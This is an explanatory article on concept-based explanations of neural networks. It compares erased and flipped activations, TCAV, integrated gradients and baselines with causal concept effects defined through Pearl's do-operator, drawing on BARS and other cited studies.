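# Removing a concept versus its causal effect: erased activations, the do-operator and generated counterfactuals in explanations of neural networks

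## Concepts, activations and baselines

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, which studies why neural networks produce their outputs. Its methods describe a prediction in terms of properties that people recognise. In this literature, a *concept* is any such property of an input, such as stripes, the colour of a bar, or a symptom mentioned in a medical note. A network that sorts photographs takes in pixel values, computes thousands of unnamed intermediate numbers, and outputs a score for each label. An engineer who wants to know why a picture got the label "zebra" can do more with an answer about stripes than with one about single pixels. The methods give each concept a number, which people interpret as the concept's importance to the prediction.

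Researchers like to test these methods first on artificial images, because they control what each image contains. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, built a set of such images called BARS. Every image contains exactly one bar, horizontal or vertical, red or green. The orientation is the class the network must predict, and the colour is the concept. Researchers choose what share of the horizontal bars is red and what share of the vertical ones, so colour can range from irrelevant to almost perfectly predictive of the class. They can also redraw any image with the bar in the other colour, keeping its position and width unchanged. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, used noisy BARS images of 100 by 100 pixels in which colour and orientation are independent, and trained one network to predict the orientation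 and another to predict the colour.

### The network in two parts

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer, so it can be split at any layer into two functions. The first, f, turns an input x into the layer's *activation* a = f(x), a vector with one number for each neuron in the layer. The second, h, turns the activation into the prediction h(a). The whole network is then F(x) = h(f(x)).

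Splitting the network into f and h does not change what it computes. Each choice of layer gives a different f and h. The split is useful because an experimenter can alter a and pass the altered vector to h without changing an image.

### Probes and concept directions

The usual tool for finding a concept in an activation is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. An analyst runs labelled inputs through f, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from them. For a two-way concept such as red or green, the classifier computes v · a + b, a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, and classifies the concept as present when the result is positive. Training the probe does not change the network's weights, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers.

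A probe that does well on new examples shows that the layer carries information about the concept in a form a linear classifier can read. It does not show that the network uses that information. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a digit-recognition network before any training, and its random layers alone cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%, even though the network had not yet learned to use the information.

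Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, derive a direction from a probe. To study stripes, they train a probe to tell activations from pictures of striped things apart from activations from random pictures. The probe's boundary is the flat surface where v · a + b = 0. The vector v is perpendicular to that surface and points to the striped side. Kim and colleagues call v a concept activation vector; *concept direction* is a plainer name. In BARS, v for a colour probe points from red to green.

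The method needs few examples. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search. But *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that v depends on which random pictures the analyst drew and on chance in the classifier's training, so it can vary between runs. Another method, which may give a different v, skips the classifier and subtracts the mean activation of the non-concept examples from the mean activation of the concept examples.

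### Testing with concept activation vectors

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the network encodes a concept, which the probe's accuracy addresses, from whether the network uses it. To address the second question, Kim and colleagues proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). For each zebra photograph, TCAV computes how quickly the zebra score rises or falls as the photograph's activation a moves a tiny step in the stripes direction v. This slope is ∇h(a) · v, the dot product of the gradient of h at a and the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive slope. A score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, a score near 0 indicates a mostly negative one, and 0.5 is neutral.

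A set of unrelated pictures also yields a direction, and therefore a score. So Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The researchers also checked TCAV against a known answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on these pictures, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then measured how much each network relied on the captions by testing it on pictures with the captions removed, and used the results as the standard for judging TCAV. The TCAV scores followed these results closely. For cabs, both measures indicated that the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks.

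The TCAV score counts the signs of the slopes and ignores their sizes. Schrouff and colleagues observe that a positive slope may go with a rise in probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9, and TCAV treats the two alike. Schnoor and colleagues add that when a concept has almost no influence, the slopes are close to zero, so small errors in the concept vector v flip their signs. More examples make v more stable, but the result can still depend on chance.

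### Integrated gradients

Slopes can also miss an input's contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with the one-variable network F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the slope gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The outputs of trained networks often flatten in this way, typically once one label has a high probability.

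Their remedy is *integrated gradients*. Choose a reference input x′, the *baseline*, walk in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and collect the slopes on the way. The credit for feature i (a pixel, say) is

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy network with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the walk and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, the distance is 2, and x gets a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The sum always comes out right in this way, a property that goes by the name of *completeness*:

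Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of F = min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, whereas the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the features on one at a time and averages over all possible orders, gives each feature half. They concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

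The same arithmetic works from an intermediate layer onwards, with a replacing x and h replacing F. The baseline is then an activation a′, and the total to explain is h(a) − h(a′). Schrouff and colleagues use this approach to combine integrated gradients with concept directions.

### What "no information" means

The analyst chooses the baseline, which determines the second term on the right-hand side of the completeness formula. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people ordinarily blame something for an outcome by comparing that outcome with what happens in its absence. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) find that every method that divides a prediction among features needs a reference point, whether or not its users state one.

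The baseline is meant to represent absence, and for photographs Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. They want the network's score on the baseline to be close to zero, and they also want the baseline to contain no signal at all. Otherwise, someone could use a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that its "elephant" score drops to zero, and the explanation would partly describe the microscope. For text, they replace each word with a vector of zeros, and admit that no actual text corresponds to this baseline.

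Zero is often a meaningful input value, however. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) imagine a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of 0 is fatal, so it is a poor way to represent an unknown reading. If a patient's reading were 0, a baseline of 0 would also make the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) zero, and the fatal reading would get no attribution. For the same reason, a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale. The alternatives they consider also have faults. A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, random noise can match some pixels by chance, and the image farthest from the original contains a good deal of information about the original.

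To measure the difficulty, Schrouff and colleagues gave several candidates to their BARS orientation network and recorded the probability it assigned to "vertical".

| Candidate for "no information" | Probability of "vertical" |
|---|---|
| Black image | 62% |
| White image | 100% |
| Pixel-by-pixel average of the images | 66% |
| Average activation | 1% to 6%, depending on the layer |
| Random noise | 60% on average, with single images near 0% or near 100% |
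| Activation chosen to leave the network undecided | 50% |

Suppose a network gives an image of a vertical bar a score of 100%. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between this score and the baseline's score. That difference is zero when the baseline is the white image and nearly 100 percentage points when it is the average activation. Both baselines are valid, but they answer different questions, and defining the baseline as "no information" does not determine which one to use.

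*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, distinguishes basic missingness, where the score for the class is near zero, from semantic missingness, where the baseline must also be a plausible input that closely resembles the original. For a scan that shows a disease, a baseline of the second kind would be something like the same patient's scan without the disease. Such a baseline is much harder to choose, because it requires a judgment about what the patient would look like if healthy.

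### Confounding

A concept's effect on a prediction is hard to measure because concepts often occur together. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a training set of photographs in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the network still recognises bicycles by their appearance alone. Cars then have practically no effect on its bicycle score, which barely changes when they are edited out of the pictures. If half the photographs contain a car and half contain a bicycle, nine in ten of the pictures with cars also contain a bicycle, against one in ten of those without. A perfect bicycle detector will therefore average 0.9 on the pictures with cars and 0.1 on the others, and anyone who compares only these averages will wrongly conclude that cars have a large effect.

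*Confounding* is a correlation between a concept and something else that affects the prediction. It may come from a common cause (busy streets have both cars and bicycles) or from how the data was collected.

Confounding can also affect the concept direction. A probe that learns "car" from such photographs can do well partly by detecting bicycles, and a step along its v may then raise the bicycle score for reasons unrelated to cars. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, and the top three were pinstripes. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that the standard methods fit each direction without regard to any other concept, so they do nothing to prevent this.

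Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, isolated the problem in a skin-cancer classifier. They pasted an artificial microscope-lens mark into test pictures. The mark had not appeared in the training data, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. They then varied the mark's correlation with melanoma in the test set from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the mark rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total over all concepts, although the classifier stayed the same.

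BARS lets an experimenter control the confounding. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars are red and 90% of the vertical bars are green. A network trained on this version would classify most of the training images correctly whether it used orientation alone or colour as well, so its accuracy on those images is a poor guide to whether it uses colour.

An analyst can find out in two ways. The first is to edit the activation so that the probe no longer detects the colour, pass the result to h, and record how far the prediction moves. The second is to redraw the bar in the other colour, run the whole network on the new image, and average the change in the prediction over many bars, which gives the causal effect of the concept. People call both results "the importance of the concept". Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure a causal effect only under assumptions about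 how the data were generated, and that users rarely state these assumptions. Schrouff and colleagues, who use the first procedure, say in an appendix that removing a concept is not equivalent to estimating its causal effect. This raises the question of when, if ever, the two results are equal.

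## The causal effect of a concept, defined with the do-operator

Redrawing a bar in the other colour is easy to describe because a short program draws the bars. For photographs or medical notes, an analyst first needs an account of how the inputs arise. Goyal and colleagues use a *structural causal model*, a list of equations in which each quantity is a function of its causes and of random noise. Theirs has two:

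(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = r(ε)

X = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, η)

C₀ is the concept under study, equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and C₁ to Cₖ are the other concepts that shape the input. The function r turns the noise ε into a full set of concept values, so any correlation between concepts comes from r. (Goyal and colleagues call r h, but here h already stands for the later part of the network.) The function g, the *generating process*, turns those values and independent noise η into the input X. In BARS, r chooses an orientation and a colour, η supplies the position and width, and g is the drawing program. For a street photograph, g includes everything from how light falls on the parked cars to the camera's signal processing.

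The equations run from concept to image, the opposite direction from a classifier. Goyal and colleagues take this idea from earlier work on handwritten digits, in which a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the marks, which become pixels. The network then computes F(X) from the image X.

### Overwriting one concept

An intervention changes one step of this process. We run r as usual, replace the value it produced for C₀ with a chosen value a, and run g with everything else unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(C₀ = a). In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) describes it as a minimally invasive intervention that sets a variable and leaves all other relationships unaltered.

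The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the difference between two such interventions, averaged over the noise:

CaCE(C₀, F) = E_g[F(X) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[F(X) | do(C₀ = 0)]

Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect. When F outputs a probability for each of several classes, CaCE is a list with one entry per class. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) reduces the list to one number by adding up the absolute values of its entries. If the average probabilities move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

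For a concept with many values, such as a digit's colour, Goyal and colleagues define the effect for a pair of values, a and b, as the average output under do(C₀ = a) minus the average output under do(C₀ = b). They also give a summary version that fixes b and averages over all the other values of a. Their printed formula divides by N, the number of values, but the divisor should be N − 1 because b is excluded. Dividing by N would assign an effect to a colour that the network ignores.

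Suppose turning a bar green raises the score for "vertical" by 0.3 when the bar is thin and lowers it by 0.3 when the bar is thick. With equal numbers of thin and thick bars, CaCE is zero, even though colour affects the score for every image. The *individual* causal concept effect avoids this problem by measuring the effect in one case at a time. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a collection of restaurant reviews with edited versions, defines it for one state of the world u, such as one diner's evening at one restaurant. It is the average output when C takes the new value and u stays fixed, minus the output on the actual review. The first term is an average because the same diner could word the same opinions in many ways.

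*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) removes that remaining freedom by fixing all the noise, using Pearl's three-step procedure. *Abduction* recovers the noise behind the actual input, *action* overwrites the concept, and *prediction* reruns the equations to produce the counterfactual input x′. The individual effect is F(x′) − F(x). For a red bar, abduction means recording its position and width, action means changing red to green, and prediction means drawing the bar again.

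### Observing a concept and setting it

An analyst who has only a pile of labelled images can compute something that looks almost the same:

E[F(X) | C₀ = 1] − E[F(X) | C₀ = 0]

This is the average output on images with the concept minus the average on images without it. In each average, the other concepts follow their distribution within that group of images, whereas under the do-operator they follow the same overall distribution in both terms. The two differences are therefore equal when C₀ is independent of the other concepts, as in the balanced version of BARS, but can otherwise differ greatly.

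In one version of the dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars are red, with equally many bars of each orientation. As with the cars and bicycles, a network that detects orientation perfectly and ignores colour has a conditional difference of 0.8 in its "horizontal" score. Goyal and colleagues found that a network trained on enough of these images did learn to ignore colour. It made the same prediction for a bar in either colour, so the CaCE of colour was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the maximum.

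Goyal and colleagues think the correlation made the TCAV score misleading, which is plausible because confounding can distort a concept direction. In another version of BARS, where 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars were red, the network did come to rely on colour, and CaCE was 0.58. The TCAV score was again 1.00, and so was the conditional difference. A network can therefore have a TCAV score of 1.0 whether it ignores colour or relies on it heavily. Even with a mild 60/40 split, where CaCE was zero, the TCAV score was 0.76 and the conditional difference was 0.21.

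The conditional difference answers a different causal question. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study how properties of a text affect its readers, and distinguish a *natural* effect from an *isolated* one. For example, humorous film scripts also tend to be optimistic. The natural effect of humour compares humorous scripts with other scripts as they are, so optimism contributes to the result. The isolated effect compares scripts with and without humour when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups. Similarly, if someone replaces a network's input pictures of cars with pictures without cars, the conditional difference correctly predicts the change in its average output, but does not show that the cars caused that change.

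### Concepts that exclude one another

The definition assumes that an analyst can set one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. For example, if "red" and "green" are separate yes-or-no concepts, switching green on while leaving red on would require an impossible bar that is both colors at once.

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, trace the problem to standard causal models in general, which allow simultaneous interventions on all variables. Nobody can set a patient's LDL cholesterol to 120, HDL to 70 and the total of the two to 180, because 120 and 70 make 190. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) has a similar example in which the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24. If someone exercises more and works less, the change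 in hours doesn't determine whether the intervention was on exercise or on work.

For colours, an easy repair is to merge the exclusive concepts into one concept with many values, so that changing red to green is a single, possible step. But "remove the red" is still ambiguous if the bar could become green, blue or yellow. Beckers and colleagues treat a change in total cholesterol as ambiguous in the same way, because it could come from LDL, which is harmful, or from HDL, which is beneficial. In their formalism, a statement about the outcome is true only if it holds for every permitted way of making the change, so "removing red lowers the score" would have to hold for each replacement colour. The many-valued CaCE instead averages over the replacements, which always yields a number, but weighting them equally is a choice.

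### Concepts with no "absent" value

Every person in a photograph has some hair colour, and every job applicant has some gender, so it makes sense to change the value. For a network that detects doctors, Goyal and colleagues write that the ideal intervention on gender would replace each male doctor with a female doctor who has the same clothes and stands in the same place. It is much less clear what setting gender to "absent" would mean. Toker and colleagues call erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender and occupation, and they apply it only to medical symptoms, which can be absent in a patient.

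Feder and colleagues treat the existence of a concept as a separate question from its value. To measure the effect of existence, they replace g with another generating process, one that produces texts as if the concept had never existed. They require the new process to use all the other concepts just as g does, since otherwise any degenerate process would qualify. This requirement is hard to meet, because a world without gender would presumably differ in other ways too, and we have no data from such a world.

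A writer can leave a subject unmentioned, so Abraham and colleagues give each aspect of a restaurant three values: positive, negative and unknown. In one of their toy examples, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter. The rating falls to two stars if the lobster is terrible instead, and to three if the review omits the lobster. The effect of good food is therefore two stars when compared with bad food, but one star when compared with no mention of the food. Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients raised the same difficulty. The do-operator does not remove it, but does require the analyst to specify both values being compared.

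A car can be set to absent in a street photograph, but something else must then fill the area it covered, which might be empty road, a shop window or a bicycle. In the structural model, the other concepts and the noise determine what was behind the car. The photograph does not show it, however, so abduction yields a range of possible scenes, and a bicycle detector may respond differently to each. Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their test sets by pasting cut-out objects onto photographs of rooms. They have the original photographs, so they know exactly which pixels each object covers.

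### Direct and total effects

Concepts can also cause one another. In the CV-screening data that Toker and colleagues constructed, gender affects the applicant's quality label only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. An analyst who changes the applicant's gender therefore has to choose whether to keep the work experience as it was or change it to what it would have been with the new gender.

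Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the standard definitions. Write M for the concepts that C₀ influences, M(1) and M(0) for the values they take under do(C₀ = 1) and do(C₀ = 0), and F(c, m) for the network's output on the input generated with C₀ = c and M = m. Averaged over the noise, the effects are:

- Total effect: F(1, M(1)) − F(0, M(0))
- Controlled direct effect: F(1, m) − F(0, m), for a fixed value m
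- Natural direct effect: F(1, M(0)) − F(0, M(0))

Suppose a screening network adds 0.1 to an applicant's score for each year of experience and ignores gender, and that women have on average two years less experience than men in the data-generating process. The direct effect of gender on the score is then zero, while the total effect is 0.2 in favour of men. A court hearing a discrimination case needs the direct effect. Pearl quotes an American ruling on whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". An employer forecasting how many women the network will shortlist needs the total effect.

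Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. In Pearl's example, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill could therefore increase the risk directly while reducing it indirectly.

Because neural networks are nonlinear, a direct effect in them can depend on the value at which the analyst holds the mediator M, unlike in a linear system. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero.

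Work on concept explanations uses the name CaCE for several of these quantities. In Goyal and colleagues' equations, r produces all the concepts at once, and overwriting C₀ leaves the others at the values r gave them. Their CaCE is therefore a direct effect, averaged over the combinations of other concepts that r produces. Toker and colleagues give each concept its own equation, so a change in gender affects education and experience before the text is written, and their CaCE is a total effect. The edited reviews of Abraham and colleagues measure something closer to the direct effect, since human editors changed one aspect and held all else constant. Anyone who compares CaCE values from different papers needs to check which effect each paper measures.

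### How much depends on the generating process

The causal effect of a concept can depend on the process that generates the images, which the subscript g in the definition denotes. Goyal and colleagues contrast the natural process behind street scenes with one that pastes a fixed picture of a car onto an existing photograph. The effect of cars on the same network may differ between the two processes, because a natural car casts a shadow and a pasted one has cut edges.

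The average effect also depends on which inputs it is averaged over. Suppose a network uses colour only on horizontal bars, where turning a bar from green to red adds 0.4 to the score. If half of all bars are horizontal, the average effect is 0.2. In the 90/10 version of BARS, nine in ten red bars are horizontal, so the average effect among red bars is 0.36. Lin and colleagues define two isolated effects, one averaged over the whole collection of texts and one over only the texts that have the property.

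The question of whether this dependence is a defect resembles an older dispute in epidemiology. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because people can lose weight by dieting or by exercise, and the two may lead to different mortality at the same weight. They preferred to speak only of the effects of things one can manipulate, such as soda consumption. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal change in obesity itself, whatever might cause it. On this view, the side effects of diet and exercise are not part of the effect of obesity. Physicians similarly speak of the effects of blood pressure without specifying what raised it.

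Pearl's reply applies quite well to concepts. If pasted cars change a bicycle score and natural cars do not, the pasting has side effects, and the cut edges are a likely cause. But the reply works only relative to a causal model. According to Pearl's later paper, the effect of a variable that nobody can manipulate is mathematically well defined when the variable is part of such a model. For an image classifier, the crucial part of that model is g, which nobody can write down for natural photographs. Pearl also grants that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", yields a range of values rather than one. "Remove the car" is also only partly specified until someone says what replaces the car.

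The choice of g is therefore best treated as part of the question, since "How much do cars matter to this network?" is incomplete until g is specified. It is an error to compute an effect under one generating process and report it as if it held under another. Toker and colleagues defend their own artificial process on related grounds. They want to test whether explanation methods recover a network's behaviour, and a network has a definite response to artificial texts whether or not the causal structure behind them matches the world's. That is a good defence of a benchmark, but a hospital that wants to know how a network will behave on its own patients' notes needs a g that resembles the process that produces those notes.

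Concept effects are easier to measure than medical ones in one respect. Pearl observes that measuring the natural direct effect would require testing the same patients twice, with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. A network, however, can quickly process both versions of an input. Goyal and colleagues make a similar point when they call the step from image to output mechanistic. The analyst can run the network at will, so the difficulty lies in obtaining the other version of the input.

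### Why adjustment for confounders is hard with images

Epidemiologists usually have no counterfactual patients either, and they often manage by adjustment. They compare treated with untreated people within groups that are alike in every confounder Z, then average over the groups:

E[F(X) | do(C₀ = 1)] = Σ_z E[F(X) | C₀ = 1, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

In BARS, we can estimate the causal effect of colour by comparing the network's outputs for red and green bars, first among horizontal bars and then among vertical ones, and averaging the two differences. If the network ignores colour, both differences are correctly zero. This works because orientation is the only confounder and every image is labelled with it.

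Photographs have an unknown number of confounders, most of them unlabeled. Cars, for example, often appear with roads, daylight, cities and certain camera angles. Goyal and colleagues conclude that in most cases nobody can hope to account for them all.

The pixels cannot serve as Z, even though they contain everything the network receives, because they come after the concept in the causal order. Once the analyst fixes the image, F(X) is fixed too, so the comparison gives zero for every concept, including those the network relies on. The analyst would also have no images to compare, because two identical images cannot differ in whether they show a car.

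A compromise is to adjust for a summary of the input that leaves the concept out. Lin and colleagues analyse this for text, and the reasoning applies equally to images. A summary that omits something relevant biases the estimate. A very detailed summary causes a different problem: it nearly determines whether the concept is present, so almost no comparable cases remain on the other side. In the 99/1 version of BARS, only one horizontal bar in a hundred is green. An estimator that weights images by the inverse of that share gives each such bar a weight of 100, and a few odd images can swing the result. Lin and colleagues express the two problems in one bound:

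|bias| ≤ σ · ν · K

Here σ² is the average squared error when the analyst predicts the outcome from the concept and the summary, ν² is the average squared weight, and K reflects the analyst's assumption about how much the omitted features matter. A more detailed summary tends to lower σ and raise ν. The analyst cannot determine K from the data, because K concerns features that the summary leaves out.

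Goyal and colleagues therefore intervene on the input instead of using adjustment. In controlled settings such as BARS, they redraw the image and compute CaCE exactly. For natural photographs, they train a generative model, a conditional autoencoder, to approximate g.

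## Erased and flipped activations, and what they compute

Editing an activation requires only the network and a probe, with no model of how images are produced. The edit is one subtraction. Schrouff and colleagues built an explanation method around such edits, and we can derive exactly what it measures with a little algebra.

### Moving along the concept direction

Write s = a · v + b for the probe's score on an activation a, and subtract some multiple λ of the concept direction:

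a′ = a − λv

The probe's score on the new activation is s − λ|v|², where |v| is the length of v. Two values of λ are of special interest:

- With λ = s/|v|², the new score is 0. This is the *erased activation*, which lies on the probe's boundary.
- With λ = 2s/|v|², the new score is −s. This is the *flipped activation*, for which the probe reports the opposite concept value with equal strength.

Take a layer with two neurons, a probe with v = (1, 1) and b = −5, and the activation a = (4, 5). The score is 4 and |v|² is 2. The erased activation is (2, 3), which scores 0, and the flipped one is (0, 1), which scores −4. If the concept is originally absent, s and λ are both negative, and the edits add a multiple of v instead of subtracting one.

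The flipped activation is the closest to a of all activations with score −s. Let a* be any activation with that score. Subtracting its score from the score of a gives (a − a*) · v = 2s. The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the distance |a − a*| is at least 2|s|/|v|. The flipped activation is at exactly this distance, since |λ| · |v| = 2|s|/|v|. Only a step parallel to v attains the minimum, so no other activation with score −s is as close. The same argument with s in place of 2s shows that the erased activation is the closest point to a on the boundary.

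Schrouff and colleagues call the erased activation the "concept-occluding" baseline, and a − λv for any positive λ a "concept-forgetting" baseline. They remark in their appendix that λ = 2 amounts to occlusion, but this does not fit their definitions. If λ is measured in units of s/|v|², λ = 1 gives occlusion and λ = 2 gives the flipped activation.

### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

TCAV looks at the slope of the prediction at a single point. Schrouff and colleagues replace this with an average slope along the straight path from a baseline a′ to the actual activation a, multiplied by the distance the path covers in the concept direction. They call the result *Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity* (ICS). For a concept direction of length 1, it is

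ICS(a, a′) = (a − a′) · v × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v dα

This is the integrated-gradients formula with the concept direction in the place of a single feature.

Suppose now that the baseline is a − λv. Completeness holds for any set of perpendicular axes, so we can choose axes of which the first points along v. The baseline differs from a only along that first axis. On every other axis the distance is zero, and so is the credit. The first axis must therefore receive the whole change in the prediction, and its credit is the ICS:

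ICS(a, a − λv) = h(a) − h(a − λv)

The right-hand side is the erasure difference. It contains no integral, so the analyst can get the score by running the rest of the network twice, instead of evaluating the slope at 50 points along the path as Schrouff and colleagues otherwise did. The score is therefore the change in the prediction when someone replaces one activation with another.

With any other baseline, such as the activation of a black image, a − a′ points in many directions at once. ICS then keeps only the part of the credit that lies along v, and completeness no longer limits its size. One such case has a simple formula. Let the last layer of a two-class network compute its probability from a weighted sum w · a plus a constant, and let the baseline be the nearest activation that leaves the network undecided. Then

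ICS = cos²θ × (h(a) − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between v and w. At 60 degrees the concept gets a quarter of the credit. Because the cosine is squared, a poorly estimated v can shrink the score of an important concept to almost nothing.

### The choice of λ

The size of an erasure difference depends on how far the edit moves the activation. Suppose the last layer assigns a class a probability of 98%, which is a log-odds of about 4, and erasing a concept lowers the log-odds by 2. The probability falls to 88%, a difference of 0.10. Flipping the concept lowers the log-odds by 4 and the probability to 50%, a difference of 0.48. The flip changes the log-odds twice as much as erasure does, but it changes the probability nearly five times as much, because probability changes slowly with log-odds when it is close to 1.

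Very long steps make even concepts with little effect look important. Erasing a second concept lowers the log-odds by only 0.05, which gives an erasure difference of about 0.001. With a λ one hundred times as large, that concept's score is 0.71. Schrouff and colleagues warn of this effect and leave the tuning of λ to future work.

Their experiments with BAM, a set of images in which objects are pasted onto unrelated scenes, indicate how much the scores depend on the baseline. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Each concept's result was its score in the network whose task requires it minus its highest score in the network whose task does not. At the last layer of a ResNet50, the median results for the same six concepts were between 0.73 and 0.92 with λ fixed at 100, between 0.15 and 0.21 with a black image as the baseline, and between 0.03 and 0.06 with the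 undecided activation. A fixed λ also has the odd effect of subtracting as much "dog" from a picture without a dog as from a picture of one.

The same choice arises in language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, edited a model that answers questions about sounds. They derived a direction for "dog" from the model's own vocabulary instead of a probe, and changed one activation in one late layer. Among 191 barking recordings that the model had correctly labelled "dog", removing the dog component changed 14 answers, and reversing it changed 53.

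### Results on BARS

Schrouff and colleagues first tested ICS on their orientation network, which they had trained on balanced BARS images. When they redrew each test image in the other colour, the output moved by 0.0011 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so colour had practically no causal effect. The network nonetheless encoded colour perfectly. In each of its three layers, a linear probe separated red from green without error. (The reverse did not hold: in a network trained to predict colour, probes for orientation did little better than chance.)

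TCAV flagged colour as significant in two of the three layers. The slopes were small, but their signs were consistent enough to pass the test. ICS stayed near zero for colour, while for orientation it was close to 50% on vertical bars and −50% on horizontal ones.

Those figures come from a black-image baseline, so they are not erasure differences. The researchers repeated the comparison with the erased activation as the baseline, and ICS again separated relevant from irrelevant concepts. On balanced data, erasing the colour and redrawing the bar therefore lead to the same conclusion about which concepts are relevant. Balance probably helps because colour and orientation are uncorrelated in such data, so training does not push the probe to mix orientation into its colour direction.

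With an erased activation, the analyst also doesn't have to search for a neutral reference. As we saw, this same network made very different predictions for the usual candidates. An erased activation keeps everything about the input except the component along v, and is not meant to be neutral overall. Black images are still used as references, for example in *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which traces concepts back to pixels with integrated gradients.

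The natural photographs had no known correct answer to check the scores against. For the class "basketball", with a white image as the baseline, ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second. TCAV gave high scores to the players' perceived gender (0.85) and race (0.91), but the ICS for these two concepts were indistinguishable from those for directions trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues add that this does not prove the network is unbiased. They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with scores for the class as a whole, and 82% when they also saw the ICS for each picture. This is fairly good evidence that the scores help people predict a network's labels, although a score could do that by tracking what is visible in the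 picture.

The method needs many training examples. Cutting the number per neuron from 30 to 0.1 reduced the gap between relevant and irrelevant concepts on BARS from 45% to 15%. This would be expected if v becomes less accurate with fewer examples and the score depends on v's angle.

### Why one direction is often too few

After a concept is erased from an activation, the original probe can no longer detect it, but a new probe may still be able to. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. A layer stores the same yes-or-no value y in two neurons, so its activation is (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Erasure produces (0, y), and a new probe can recover y from the second neuron. The network's accuracy collapses if its later layers use the first neuron, but nothing changes if they use the second. Because the concept is still available in both cases, neither outcome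 shows whether the network could perform its task without it.

Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, one type of network lost close to a third of its accuracy after the removal, even though the refitted probe was as accurate as before.

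Flipping an activation removes even less than erasing does. Flipping is a reflection, so doing it twice restores the original activation, and a probe with its sign reversed predicts the concept as accurately as before.

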